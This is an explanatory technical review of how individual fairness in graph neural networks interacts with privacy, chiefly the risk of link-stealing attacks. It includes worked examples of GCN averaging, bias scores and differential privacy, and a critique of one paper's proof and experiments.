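# Fairness and privacy in graph neural networks: how improving one affects the other

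## Graph neural networks and the kinds of fairness and privacy asked of them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as people or companies, and the edges that connect them, such as friendships or sales. To predict something about a node, the model combines the node's features with those of its neighbours. GNNs are used in finance, healthcare and the study of social networks (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, 2022). In these fields, a prediction can lead to someone being denied a loan, and the training data is often confidential. Users therefore want a model to be accurate, treat people fairly and keep their data private. For some years, researchers worked on fairness and privacy separately. *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yuan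 and Pan, 2023) was among the first papers to examine how improving one affects the other.

In credit scoring, for example, *DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses six years of Korean electronic tax invoices to build a graph of businesses. Each edge joins a buyer to a seller and is weighted by the size of the trade. The model predicts whether each business will default within the following year. It is meant for small firms and sole proprietors, whose financial statements are often missing or out of date. Businesses that had traded with a defaulted partner later defaulted more often, so the edges carry information that a firm's own record lacks. In a trial with a credit rating agency, using the model's predictions alongside the existing credit score raised approval rates by 7 to 11 percentage points, with no rise in defaults among the approved firms.

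A sole proprietor on such a graph could lose a loan because a customer failed, and could reasonably ask whether a similar business got the same decision. The training data also includes the proprietor's list of customers, and someone who sees only the model's scores may be able to recover part of that list.

Much of the research on fairness uses graphs of individual borrowers. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, introduced the German Credit graph, whose nodes are 1,000 clients of a German bank. Its sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic that should not drive predictions or should stay hidden, is gender. The clients have no known ties, so Agarwal and colleagues drew an edge wherever two credit accounts looked alike. *Networked Inequality* (2023) points out that the dataset is "not natively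 a graph", which limits what results on it can show about real networks. The two Pokec graphs are closer to real networks. *Taipan* (2026) describes them as friendships among users of a social network in two provinces of Slovakia, with about 67,000 people in each.

### How a graph neural network makes a prediction

In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the labels of the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) for this task in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In Cora, one of their test graphs, the nodes are 2,708 research papers, the edges are citations, and each paper's label is one of seven classes. The model learned from the labels of 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total, but had the text features and citations of every paper. On a credit graph, the label would be "defaults"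 or "repays".

A GCN consists of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ(Â H W), with Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

H has one row of numbers for each node, which in the first layer are the node's features. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Â encodes the graph's connections. It is built from the matrix A, which has a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Adding the identity matrix I makes each node its own neighbour, and the diagonal matrix D holds each node's number of neighbours, including itself. To compute a node's new value, the layer adds up the old values of the node and its neighbours, after dividing each by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts.

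Suppose there are three businesses, where P trades with Q and Q trades with R. Their only feature is 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and only P has missed one. The neighbour counts, which include the business itself, are 2, 3 and 2. W is set to 1 so that the layers only average. After one layer, P has 1/2 = 0.50, Q has 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 and R has 0, so Q looks almost as risky as P despite never missing a payment. After a second layer, the values are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17. P's missed payment now raises R's value too, although R has never traded with P. The difference between the highest and lowest values falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first layer and to 0.25 after the second.

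Li, Han and Wu (2018) showed in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* that this averaging is a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. They argue that the smoothing is the main reason GCNs work. On Cora, with 20 labels per class, a two-layer network classified 56% of papers correctly without the averaging step and 80% with it. However, they also proved that if the smoothing is repeated enough times, all the nodes in a connected part of the graph converge to values that depend only on how many neighbours each has, so the model can no longer tell them apart by their features. On a social network of 34 people, an untrained GCN separated the two factions fairly well with two layers but mixed them up with three or more.

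Two other designs recur in the experiments on fairness and privacy. The graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), summarises a fixed-size sample of a node's neighbours and keeps the node's own representation alongside that summary.

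Averaging helps because most graphs in this research show homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label or attribute. Zhang and colleagues report homophily values of 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for Citeseer and 0.80 for Pubmed, all citation graphs, where 1 would mean that every edge joins two papers of the same class. A graph can have high homophily in the label and low homophily in a sensitive attribute, or the reverse. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) measures both, and warns that averaging can make unfairness worse where connected people tend to share the sensitive attribute. Agarwal and colleagues explain that people of the same race or age connect to one another, so averaging gives them similar representations, and predictions then follow race or age even if nobody intended it.

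These graphs are also sparse, with no edge between nearly all pairs of nodes. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.67 million pairs, and a citation links only 5,429 of those pairs, or one in 675. In the larger Pokec graph, about one pair in 3,700 has an edge. The German Credit graph is much denser, with an edge for one pair in 22.

Averaging and homophily make the predictions for connected nodes similar. The model averages each node's features into the other's representation, the two nodes often share other neighbours, and their true labels probably match. Much of the fairness and privacy behaviour described below stems from this similarity.

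### Fairness between individuals and between groups

Individual fairness requires that similar nodes receive similar predictions. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, and Kang, He and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *InFoRM* that this may require expert judgement on legal, ethical or social matters. One convenient measure, Jaccard similarity, needs only the graph's edges. It is the number of neighbours two nodes share, divided by the number of nodes that are neighbours of at least one of them, again counting each node as its own neighbour. In the example of the three businesses, P has the neighbours P and Q, Q has all three, and R has Q and R. P and Q share two neighbours out of three, so their similarity is 2/3. The similarity is also 2/3 for Q and R, and 1/3 for P and R.

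Zhang and colleagues chose this measure partly because edges are available even when node features are not. But it is a limited measure of similarity, because two nodes more than two steps apart share no neighbours and so have a similarity of zero. Two borrowers that far apart in the graph can therefore receive opposite predictions without violating individual fairness, even if their incomes and repayment records are identical.

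Kang and colleagues began with a strict condition: for every pair, the squared difference between the two predictions must not exceed a tolerance divided by the pair's similarity. Since few models could satisfy that for every pair, they relaxed it to a total, the bias score

Tr(YᵀL_SY).

Y holds the predictions, one row per node. L_S is the Laplacian of the similarity matrix S, which is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums minus S, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The formula multiplies the similarity of each pair of nodes by the squared difference between their predictions, then adds up the results, counting each pair once, so a lower total means fairer predictions.

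Suppose a model gives P, Q and R default probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The bias score is 2/3 × 0.09 + 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the model moves its predictions to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score drops to 0.027. If it predicts 0.5 for everyone, the score is zero but the model is useless, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. Developers can add the score to the quantity that the model minimises in training, which is called fairness regularisation.

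Group fairness compares groups that a sensitive attribute defines. The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions, for example the share of women and the share of men whom a lender approves:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

where ŷ is the prediction and s the group. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, restricted to people who truly are positive, such as those who would in fact repay:

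|P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|.

These two gaps can differ even for a perfect model. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men in the original German Credit data are labelled "bad" customers. A model that classified every client correctly would approve 64.8% of the women and 72.3% of the men. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, because it would approve every creditworthy client of either sex, but its statistical parity gap would be 7.5 percentage points. To close that gap, the lender would have to refuse some creditworthy men or approve some women labelled "bad". Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how much one trusts the labels.

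Agarwal and colleagues use another notion, counterfactual fairness, which requires a node's representation to stay the same if only that node's sensitive attribute changes.

A model can satisfy individual fairness perfectly while failing group fairness as badly as possible. For example, a lender might have six applicants, three women and three men, all of whom would repay. Edges connect all the women to one another and all the men to one another, but no edge joins a woman to a man. The Jaccard similarity is 1 within each trio and 0 between them. The lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability above 0.5. If the model gives every woman 0.2 and every man 0.8, the bias score is 0, the best possible. Yet the lender refuses all the women and approves all the men, so both group gaps are 1, the worst possible.

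The reverse failure is also possible. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to two of the women and two of the men, and 0.1 to the remaining woman and man. Each group has an approval rate of two thirds, so both gaps are 0. But each trio contains two pairs whose predictions differ by 0.8 despite a similarity of 1, so the bias score is 4 × 0.8² = 2.56.

The case with three refused women is the more worrying of the two, because averaging alone can move a GNN towards it when people connect mostly within their own group. It also shows that the bias score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If the measure had been based on income, and the women and men had similar incomes, the same predictions would have received a poor bias score.

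Experiments therefore need to report the measures separately. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports the parity gap, the opportunity gap and a consistency score for individual fairness, and these measures can rank models differently. In one comparison, FairGNN, a method for group fairness, had a smaller parity gap than the model Diag-NSD (5.2 points against 11.4) but a larger opportunity gap (8.0 against 4.6). The variation between runs was about as large as these differences, so the rankings may be due to chance.

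### What a graph model can leak

A graph holds at least three kinds of private information about a person: whom they are connected to, whether they are in the data, and what their sensitive attributes are. A different attack targets each one. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that protecting one person is harder in a graph than in an ordinary table, because one person's record contains information about their neighbours.

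Link stealing means inferring from a model's predictions whether two nodes were connected in the training graph. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack. In its hardest setting, the attacker knows nothing about the nodes or the graph and can only query the model, which returns a probability for each class. The attacker measures the distance between two nodes' predictions and guesses that the closest pairs have an edge. This works because averaging across connected nodes makes their predictions similar. He and colleagues describe a plausible way to get such access. A social network that uses an outside company's tool to detect fake accounts may have to send that company the model's predictions for debugging.

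Researchers test the attack by training a GNN on a graph whose edges are known, running the attack on connected and unconnected pairs of nodes, and comparing its guesses with the true edges. They usually score it by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the attack rates a random connected pair above a random unconnected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two connected pairs get closeness ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 and two unconnected pairs get 0.7 and 0.2, the connected pair has the higher rating in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Researchers can calculate the AUC without choosing a cut-off above which a pair counts as connected, whereas a real attacker would set one to suit their purpose.

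He and colleagues reached AUCs above 0.95 in several cases. On Citeseer, an attacker with the nodes' features, part of the graph and a second dataset to practise on reached 0.977, while one with only the features reached 0.878.

An attack can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags, because true edges are so rare. Suppose an attack on Cora flags 90% of the real citations and 5% of the unconnected pairs. It would flag 4,886 real edges and about 183,000 unconnected pairs, so fewer than 3% of the flagged pairs would be real edges. The danger is greater when the attacker already suspects a particular connection, or looks only at the few closest pairs.

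Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a given person, node or link was in the training data. Dai and colleagues give the example of a GNN trained on a network of COVID-19 patients, where being in the graph reveals a diagnosis. The attack exploits overfitting, which makes a model's predictions different, and often more confident, on data it was trained on. An attacker typically trains an imitation of the target model on part of a similar dataset and compares its predictions on that part with its predictions on the rest. A simple classifier can learn the difference and then be applied to the real model's predictions. Testers score the attack on nodes whose membership they know, again by AUC or by the share of correct guesses.

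In attribute inference, an attacker tries to infer a person's sensitive attribute from a model's outputs or internal representations. The attacker trains a small network to predict the attribute from representations, using people whose attribute is known, and then applies it to the target. Accuracy can be misleading when one value of the attribute is much more common than the others. In the Credit graph, which has 30,000 credit card users, *Taipan* reports up to 10.17 people in the majority for each one in the minority. If the attribute has two values, an attacker who always guesses the majority is right 91% of the time without learning anything, but has an AUC of 0.5.

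### Differential privacy

Tests of this kind show how well known attacks do, and a better attack may come along later. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker tries. It requires some randomness in the algorithm. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and any set O of possible outputs, a randomised algorithm M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O].

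The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one unit of data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is over 22,000, which provides almost no guarantee. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. The survey by Dai and colleagues reverses the relationship between ε and protection. A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which allows small violations of the bound.

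Differential privacy on a graph can protect different units of data, which Mueller, Usynin and colleagues (2022) review in *Sok*. Under edge differential privacy, D and D′ differ in one edge, so an observer learns little about whether any one edge exists. Under node differential privacy, they differ in a node and all its edges, which protects a person's presence but is harder to achieve. The difference is large in the German Credit graph, where the average client has about 44 edges. With an edge guarantee of ε = 0.1, the bound loosens from a factor of 1.11 for one edge to e^4.4, or about 81, for 44 edges changed at once.

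Both versions may rely on a trusted organisation that holds the true data and adds noise during the computation. Local differential privacy has no such organisation, because each owner randomises their own data before anyone collects it. The simplest method is randomised response, an old survey technique. Say a bank wants to know how many of its clients are foreign workers. Each client tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Everyone gives the true answer with probability 3/4. A foreign worker is three times as likely to say "yes" as another client, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. For any other ε, clients should give the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

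The bank learns little from any single answer, but it can estimate the true share of "yes" answers. If 40% say "yes" and the true share is x, then 0.40 = 0.75x + 0.25(1 − x), which gives x = 30%. The same method works on edges, with a random flip for each possible connection, but on a sparse graph the result contains far more false edges than true ones.

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data, such as an edge, can affect what an output reveals. It does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If most people in a certain part of a network are foreign workers, an attacker can guess that a newcomer there is one too, and the guess would be just as good if the newcomer had never given the bank any data. A model can therefore have a strong edge-level privacy guarantee and still expose a sensitive attribute.

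### One question for each pair of notions

Fairness and privacy each have several definitions, so whether they conflict is a separate question for each pair of definitions. Zhang and colleagues studied individual fairness, based on Jaccard similarity, together with the secrecy of edges. They found that the two conflict, but caution that this may not hold for other definitions or other kinds of graph.

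Individual fairness pulls the predictions of connected nodes closer together. Link-stealing attackers look for that closeness, so this kind of fairness probably conflicts with keeping links private. Statistical parity weakens the association between predictions and a sensitive attribute. Attribute inference exploits that association, so statistical parity and attribute privacy should help each other to some extent. The definitions alone don't indicate whether differential privacy helps or harms fairness, since its noise may reduce accuracy more for some people than for others.

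## Individual fairness and the secrecy of connections

Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that if a GNN is trained on a homophilous and sparse graph, improving its individual fairness makes the graph's edges easier to steal. Their proof contains a counting error and relies on assumptions that do not always hold. They also test the proposition by attacking models trained with and without fairness regularisation. Leakage usually rose a little with regularisation, but it fell in three cases out of eleven.

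### The argument step by step

Zhang and colleagues start from the distance between the model's predictions for two nodes. They call this distance d₁ if an edge joins the nodes and d₀ if none does, and they define the privacy risk as the gap between the two averages:

risk = |mean d₀ − mean d₁|.

The wider the gap, the more easily an attacker can tell connected pairs from unconnected ones. Their proof that fairness widens the gap has three steps:

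1. The Jaccard similarity of two nodes is positive if they are one or two steps apart in the graph, and zero if they are farther apart. Connected nodes belong to each other's neighbourhoods, and nodes two steps apart share the node between them.
2. Lowering the bias score therefore brings pairs within two steps closer together and leaves more distant pairs, which have no weight in the score, almost unchanged.
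3. In a sparse graph, nearly all unconnected pairs are more than two steps apart. The average distance falls for connected pairs and hardly changes for unconnected ones, so the gap widens.

In the previous section's example, businesses P, Q and R trade in a chain, with a similarity of 2/3 for each trading pair and 1/3 for P and R. Suppose a second chain, X, Y and Z, has no trade with the first. Of the 15 pairs among the six businesses, four are connected, two are two steps apart (P and R, X and Z), and nine have no path between them. The model predicts default probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the first chain and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The predictions differ by 0.2 for every connected pair and by 0.4 on average for the unconnected pairs.

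Fairness training then halves the differences within each chain, so the predictions become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the second. The bias score drops from 0.213 to 0.053. Connected pairs now differ by 0.1. The nine pairs that span the two chains still differ by 0.4 on average, but P and R are closer, as are X and Z, so the average for all unconnected pairs falls to 0.36. The gap between connected and unconnected pairs therefore grows from 0.20 to 0.26. The attack's AUC rises from 0.82 (counting ties as half) to 1, because every connected pair is now closer than every unconnected pair.

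The first step of the proof depends on counting each node as its own neighbour. The paper's definition of Jaccard similarity excludes the node, but the proof includes it because a GCN does so when it averages. If the node were excluded, P and Q would share no neighbours and have a similarity of 0, while P and R, which both trade only with Q, would have a similarity of 1. The penalty would then pull together two businesses that do not trade with each other and would not apply to the pairs that do. The choice matters less in a graph where most connected pairs share a third neighbour, as friends usually do.

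### How many unconnected pairs are two steps apart

The third step needs pairs two steps apart to be rare, and Zhang and colleagues support it with a calculation. In a graph of n nodes, they write the expected number of neighbours that a node has in its own class as (n − 1)p, and in the other class as (n − 1)q. The average number of neighbours is then m = (n − 1)(p + q). They put the share of unconnected pairs that are two steps apart at

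(p + q)² / (1 − (p + q)).

This seems to omit a factor of n − 1. A node has m neighbours, each of which has about m neighbours of its own, so about m² two-step paths start at the node. In the paper's notation, m² is (n − 1)²(p + q)², but the calculation has only (n − 1)(p + q)². Since the node has no edge to n − 1 − m others, the corrected share is

m² / (n − 1 − m).

For Cora, which has 2,708 papers with about four neighbours each, the published formula puts the share of unconnected pairs that are two steps apart at about two in a million, while the corrected formula gives 16/2,703, or 0.6%. The true share will differ somewhat, because heavily cited papers put more pairs two steps apart than the average suggests, while several paths may lead to the same paper. But even at 1% or 2%, these pairs would barely change the average for all unconnected pairs, so this part of the argument still holds.

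Counts from other graphs support this. *GRAPHGINI* (Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of pairs with non-zero similarity in three graphs, using a similarity measure that also depends on shared neighbours. In Pokec-n, one of the two Slovak friendship graphs, 32.8 million of the 2.2 billion pairs have non-zero similarity, or 1.5%. The share is 1.8% for Income, a graph of 14,821 people in which the model predicts who earns over $50,000, and 0.4% for Credit. If the counts include each pair in both directions, the shares are half as large.

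However, the step fails on a dense graph. The average client in the German Credit graph has about 44 neighbours and so about 1,900 two-step paths, but lacks an edge to only about 955 other clients. If the edges were random, about 86% of unconnected pairs would be two steps apart. The real share may be lower, since the edges join clients who look alike and many paths stay within the same small group. Still, the penalty would pull together a large share of the unconnected pairs along with the connected ones, and the gap might not widen.

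The argument therefore holds only if m² is much smaller than n. The paper defines sparsity as most pairs having no edge, which is a weaker condition. In a network of 10,000 people (n) with 100 friends each (m), only 1% of pairs are friends, yet two strangers would have one friend in common on average.

This count depends only on the sum of p and q, not on homophily. But the proof requires homophily for an unstated condition, that connected pairs start out closer than unconnected ones. If connected pairs started out farther apart, pulling them together would narrow the gap.

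Density also affects the attack, with or without fairness training. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, studied a simplified GNN that only averages and multiplies by weights. They proved that on a large random graph where nodes have few neighbours (on the order of log n for n nodes), an attacker can find every edge with very few false alarms if each node has enough features, even when connected nodes have nothing else in common. On a dense graph with a few groups, they proved that the attacker's error stays above a fixed level whatever cut-off the attacker chooses. They suggest that the model then reveals who belongs to the same group but not who is connected to whom. So on dense graphs, the argument about fairness is weaker, and this attack also reveals less about connections.

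### Whether distant pairs stay where they are

The second step of the proof assumes that the penalty does not affect distant pairs. The formula for the bias score excludes them, but a GNN applies the same weights to every node, so training cannot change the predictions for P and Q without affecting those for other nodes. One easy way for a model to lower its bias score is to make less confident predictions for every node.

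Suppose training moves all six predictions in the example of the two chains halfway towards 0.5. The bias score falls by the same amount as before, but the gap between connected and unconnected pairs shrinks by half. The AUC stays the same because the order of the distances does not change.

| Predictions for P, Q, R and X, Y, Z | Bias score | Mean distance, connected | Mean distance, unconnected | Gap | AUC |
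|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Each chain pulled together: 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| All moved towards 0.5: 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The same improvement in fairness can therefore make edges much easier to steal or no easier at all. Ordinary training counteracts a general loss of confidence because it rewards confidence in the right label. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model's design and how heavily its developers weight the penalty.

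The proposition concerns the gap between two averages, but the experiments measure AUC, which compares individual pairs. Suppose four equally similar connected pairs have distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and every unconnected pair has a distance of 0.4. The gap between the average distances is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.75. If training changes the four distances to 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.45, the bias score falls by 16% and the gap widens to 0.175, but the AUC drops to 0.5.

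That case is contrived because two of the connected pairs end up farther apart than most connected pairs were before. If no connected pair moved apart and no distant pair moved at all, the AUC could fall by at most the share of unconnected pairs that are two steps apart, which is tiny in a sparse graph. The assumption about distant pairs is the more serious weakness.

### What happened when fairness training was the only change

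Zhang and colleagues trained each model twice on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, once normally and once with the bias score added to the training loss. They report that their GCN has 16 hidden layers, but they probably meant 16 hidden units, as He and colleagues used. They then ran the simplest link-stealing attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's predictions. The attack can measure the distance between two predictions in eight ways, including Euclidean and cosine distance, and the figures below are AUCs averaged over all eight.

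With a GCN, fairness training raised the attack's AUC on all three graphs:

- On Cora, bias fell by 35.5% and the AUC rose by 1.8%. The model's accuracy went from 86.1% to 85.4%.
- On Citeseer, bias fell by 32.4% and the AUC rose by 1.9%. Accuracy went from 63.7% to 63.1%.
- On Pubmed, bias fell by 84.7% and the AUC rose by 3.5%. Accuracy went from 85.4% to 83.4%.

The changes in bias and AUC are relative, so an AUC of 0.90 that rises by 1.8% becomes 0.916. These increases in AUC are small, and the risk was already large. For someone with reason to fear the exposure of their contacts, the attack's success on an ordinary GNN is a greater concern than the increase caused by the fairness penalty.

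The paper also covers GAT and GraphSAGE, but it shows their loss of accuracy only in charts. The size of the loss can be calculated from a composite score the paper reports. The last column of the table gives a correlation that the paper uses as further evidence of conflict.

| Model | Graph | Change in bias | Change in attack AUC | Size of accuracy change | Correlation of influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
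| GCN | Cora | −35.5% | +1.8% | 0.9% | −0.66 |
| GCN | Citeseer | −32.4% | +1.9% | 0.9% | −0.51 |
| GCN | Pubmed | −84.7% | +3.5% | 2.3% | −0.41 |
| GAT | Cora | −51.9% | +2.0% | 1.1% | 0.26 |
| GAT | Citeseer | −38.0% | +2.4% | 0.5% | −0.96 |
| GAT | Pubmed | −61.5% | +1.5% | 0.6% | 0.52 |
| GraphSAGE | Cora | −99.99% | −1.5% | 9.1% | 0.87 |
| GraphSAGE | Citeseer | −92.5% | −0.3% | 5.3% | −0.24 |
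| GraphSAGE | Pubmed | −99.6% | +3.4% | 3.6% | 0.25 |

Leakage rose in all six cases with GCN and GAT, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so a change as small as the 0.3% fall for GraphSAGE on Citeseer may be. Larger improvements in fairness did not reliably bring larger rises in leakage. With GAT, for example, bias fell most on Pubmed, where leakage rose least.

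Averaging over eight distances also hides what a competent attacker would achieve, because such an attacker would use the best one. When He and colleagues ran this attack on Citeseer, the AUC was 0.96 with the best distance and 0.80 with the worst. A change in the average may not match the change for the best distance.

The attack's measured accuracy also depends on which unconnected pairs it has to reject. He and colleagues drew theirs at random, and on a sparse graph a random pair is almost always far apart. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, their AUCs mostly measure how well an attacker can tell a person's friends from strangers. Telling friends from friends of friends is harder, and fairness training might make it harder still. Suppose two connected people have ten friends each, including each other, but no friends in common. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.1, while two unconnected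 people whose only friends are the same two people have a similarity of 0.5. The penalty therefore pulls the unconnected pair together five times as strongly. Fairness training might then help an attacker work out which circle a person belongs to but make it harder to tell whom in that circle the person knows.

### Where leakage fell

The third fall in attack AUC, after the two with GraphSAGE, was on Credit, one of two graphs that Zhang and colleagues added to test weaker homophily. Credit has a homophily of 0.62 and the other graph, Enzymes, has 0.66, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for the citation graphs. On Credit, fairness training lowered bias by 12.6%, attack AUC by 15.6% and accuracy by 6.6%. On Enzymes, it lowered bias by 37.3% and accuracy by 3.6%, but raised attack AUC by 2.2%.

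The paper concludes that the conflict "could be limited or non-existent" when homophily is weak. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the two weakly homophilous graphs, Credit, supports it. On the other, Enzymes, leakage with a GCN rose more than on Cora or Citeseer. The paper counts Enzymes as a milder case because its composite score is closer to zero, but that score divides by the loss of accuracy, which was about four times as large on Enzymes as on Cora.

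The loss of accuracy may be part of the explanation. Link-stealing attacks get much of their information from the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. An attacker who knew the true class of every paper in Cora could guess that papers in the same class cite each other. About 81% of citations are within a class, and if the seven classes were equal in size, about 86% of unconnected pairs would be in different classes. With no other information, the attacker's AUC would be the average of these two figures, about 0.83. With two equal classes and a homophily of 0.62, as on Credit, the same method would reach only 0.56.

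A model that separates the classes less well therefore gives an attacker less information about the edges. Zhang and colleagues similarly infer from a simplified two-class model that more accurate GNNs leak more. In that model, an edge between two nodes of the same class changes the expected distance between their representations by an amount proportional to the distance between the class averages.

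Fairness training could then have two opposing effects. It draws neighbours together, which helps the attacker, but it can also blur the classes, which hinders the attacker. The results fit this account. Leakage fell in the three cases where accuracy changed most: GraphSAGE on Cora (9.1%), Credit (6.6%) and GraphSAGE on Citeseer (5.3%). In the other eight, accuracy changed by less than 4% and leakage rose. Eleven cases from one paper are too few to confirm the account, and a large loss of accuracy may only mean that the penalty was very heavy.

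GraphSAGE's results suggest a heavy penalty. On Cora, bias fell to about a ten-thousandth of its original value. Since the score squares each difference, the predictions for similar nodes were typically about a hundredth as far apart as before. Yet accuracy changed by only 9%, so the model must still have ranked the right class first for most papers. One would expect both results if the model had become less confident about every paper, as in the third row of the example with six businesses. The order of the distances, and therefore the AUC, would then change little.

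These falls also apply to only one attack. Developers often use GraphSAGE to make predictions about people who were not in the training graph, and an attacker must then supply a person's neighbourhood with each query. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) designed ten attacks for that situation and found that attackers could steal edges from the training graph even without supplying any neighbours. A model that resists the simplest attack slightly better may be no safer against these ten.

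Sirohi and colleagues explain that the edges in Credit come from similarities between people's features. Someone who had the features and knew the rule for connecting people could rebuild the edges without attacking the model, so the drop in leakage on Credit is weak evidence about whether a fair model would protect real relationships such as friendships or trades. If Zhang and colleagues used the same version of the graph, its low share of two-step pairs also rules out density as the reason for the drop.

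### The correlations between bias and leakage

The last column of the table above comes from a different kind of test, which uses influence functions. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one node were removed from its training data. Zhang and colleagues estimated how removing each labelled node would affect bias and privacy risk, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that removals that make the model fairer also make it more private, while −1 would mean that they make it less private.

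They report that the correlations are below 0.3 and take this as a sign that the two goals are not aligned. But the correlations for GAT on Pubmed (0.52) and GraphSAGE on Cora (0.87) are well above 0.3. Of the nine correlations, five are negative and four are positive. All three for GCN are negative, which fits the proposition. Those for the other two models range from −0.96 to 0.87 with no clear pattern.

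The correlations also predict the results of fairness training poorly. If they captured the same conflict, fairness training should increase leakage where the correlation is negative and reduce it where the correlation is positive. This happened in five of the nine cases, about what would be expected by chance. For GAT on Pubmed, for instance, the correlation is positive, but fairness training raised leakage by 1.5%.

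One reason for the mismatch may be that leaving out training nodes is not the same as adding a penalty. Another is the measure of risk. For this test the authors divided the gap between the averages by the spread of the distances:

2 |mean d₀ − mean d₁| / (var d₀ + var d₁).

Halving every distance halves the numerator of this fraction but quarters the denominator, so the measured risk doubles even though an attacker who ranks pairs by distance would gain nothing. The correlations are therefore weak evidence either way, and the attacks on trained models deserve more weight.

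### Other measures of similarity and newer methods

Besides the graph and the definition of similarity, Zhang and colleagues say that the GNN's design and the evaluation measures might change their result. The definition of similarity matters most for the proof, because individual fairness often judges similarity by the nodes' features instead of their edges.

Similarity based on features picks out different pairs from similarity based on edges. In *SaGIF*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the ten nodes most similar to each node by features with the ten most similar by edges, in a citation graph and two co-author graphs. For most nodes, the two lists had little overlap. The features in these graphs record which words a paper or author uses, so any two nodes with a word in common have some similarity, however far apart they are in the graph. A penalty based on such features would act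 on many unconnected pairs, and the first step of the proof would no longer hold. Connected nodes might still come closer together, since they often resemble each other, but so would unconnected papers on the same subject, so leakage could rise or fall.

The conflict also depends on how researchers score fairness. Zhu and colleagues use rankings instead of the bias score. For each node, they check whether the nodes most similar to it in the data also have the most similar predictions. A model can't improve this score by becoming less confident about everyone, because only the order counts. If similarity were based on edges, a perfect score would mean that each person's predictions were closest to those of the people with whom they share the most neighbours. A link-stealing attacker wants nearly the same list of people. Fairness measured this way would probably conflict with the secrecy of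 edges more consistently than a low bias score does. In their main comparisons, however, Zhu and colleagues measured similarity by features.

Their method, SaGIF, gives the model an additional description of each node, which records its position in a second graph that connects similar nodes. With a GCN on Cora, it raised the ranking score slightly, from 58.6 to 58.9, and did not make the model's predictions worse. On one of the co-author graphs, the score rose from 45.6 to 53.1. If leakage on Credit fell because the model lost accuracy, SaGIF would not bring that benefit. The additional description might also leak edges itself, because the original graph usually contributes half the weight when they calculate similarity. They ran no attacks, so their results don't test either possibility.

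GraphGini, the method of Sirohi and colleagues, is closer to the case the proposition describes. It penalises the same expression as the bias score, but applies it to the nodes' representations, and is also designed to give different groups equal levels of individual fairness. In the main experiments, similarity depends on shared neighbours. On Pokec-n with a GCN, GraphGini lowered individual unfairness by 97%, while the AUC of the model's predictions fell from 0.77 to 0.74. The 2024 paper reports accuracy, individual fairness and differences between groups, but no test of leakage. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *GraphGini*, mentions no privacy measure either.

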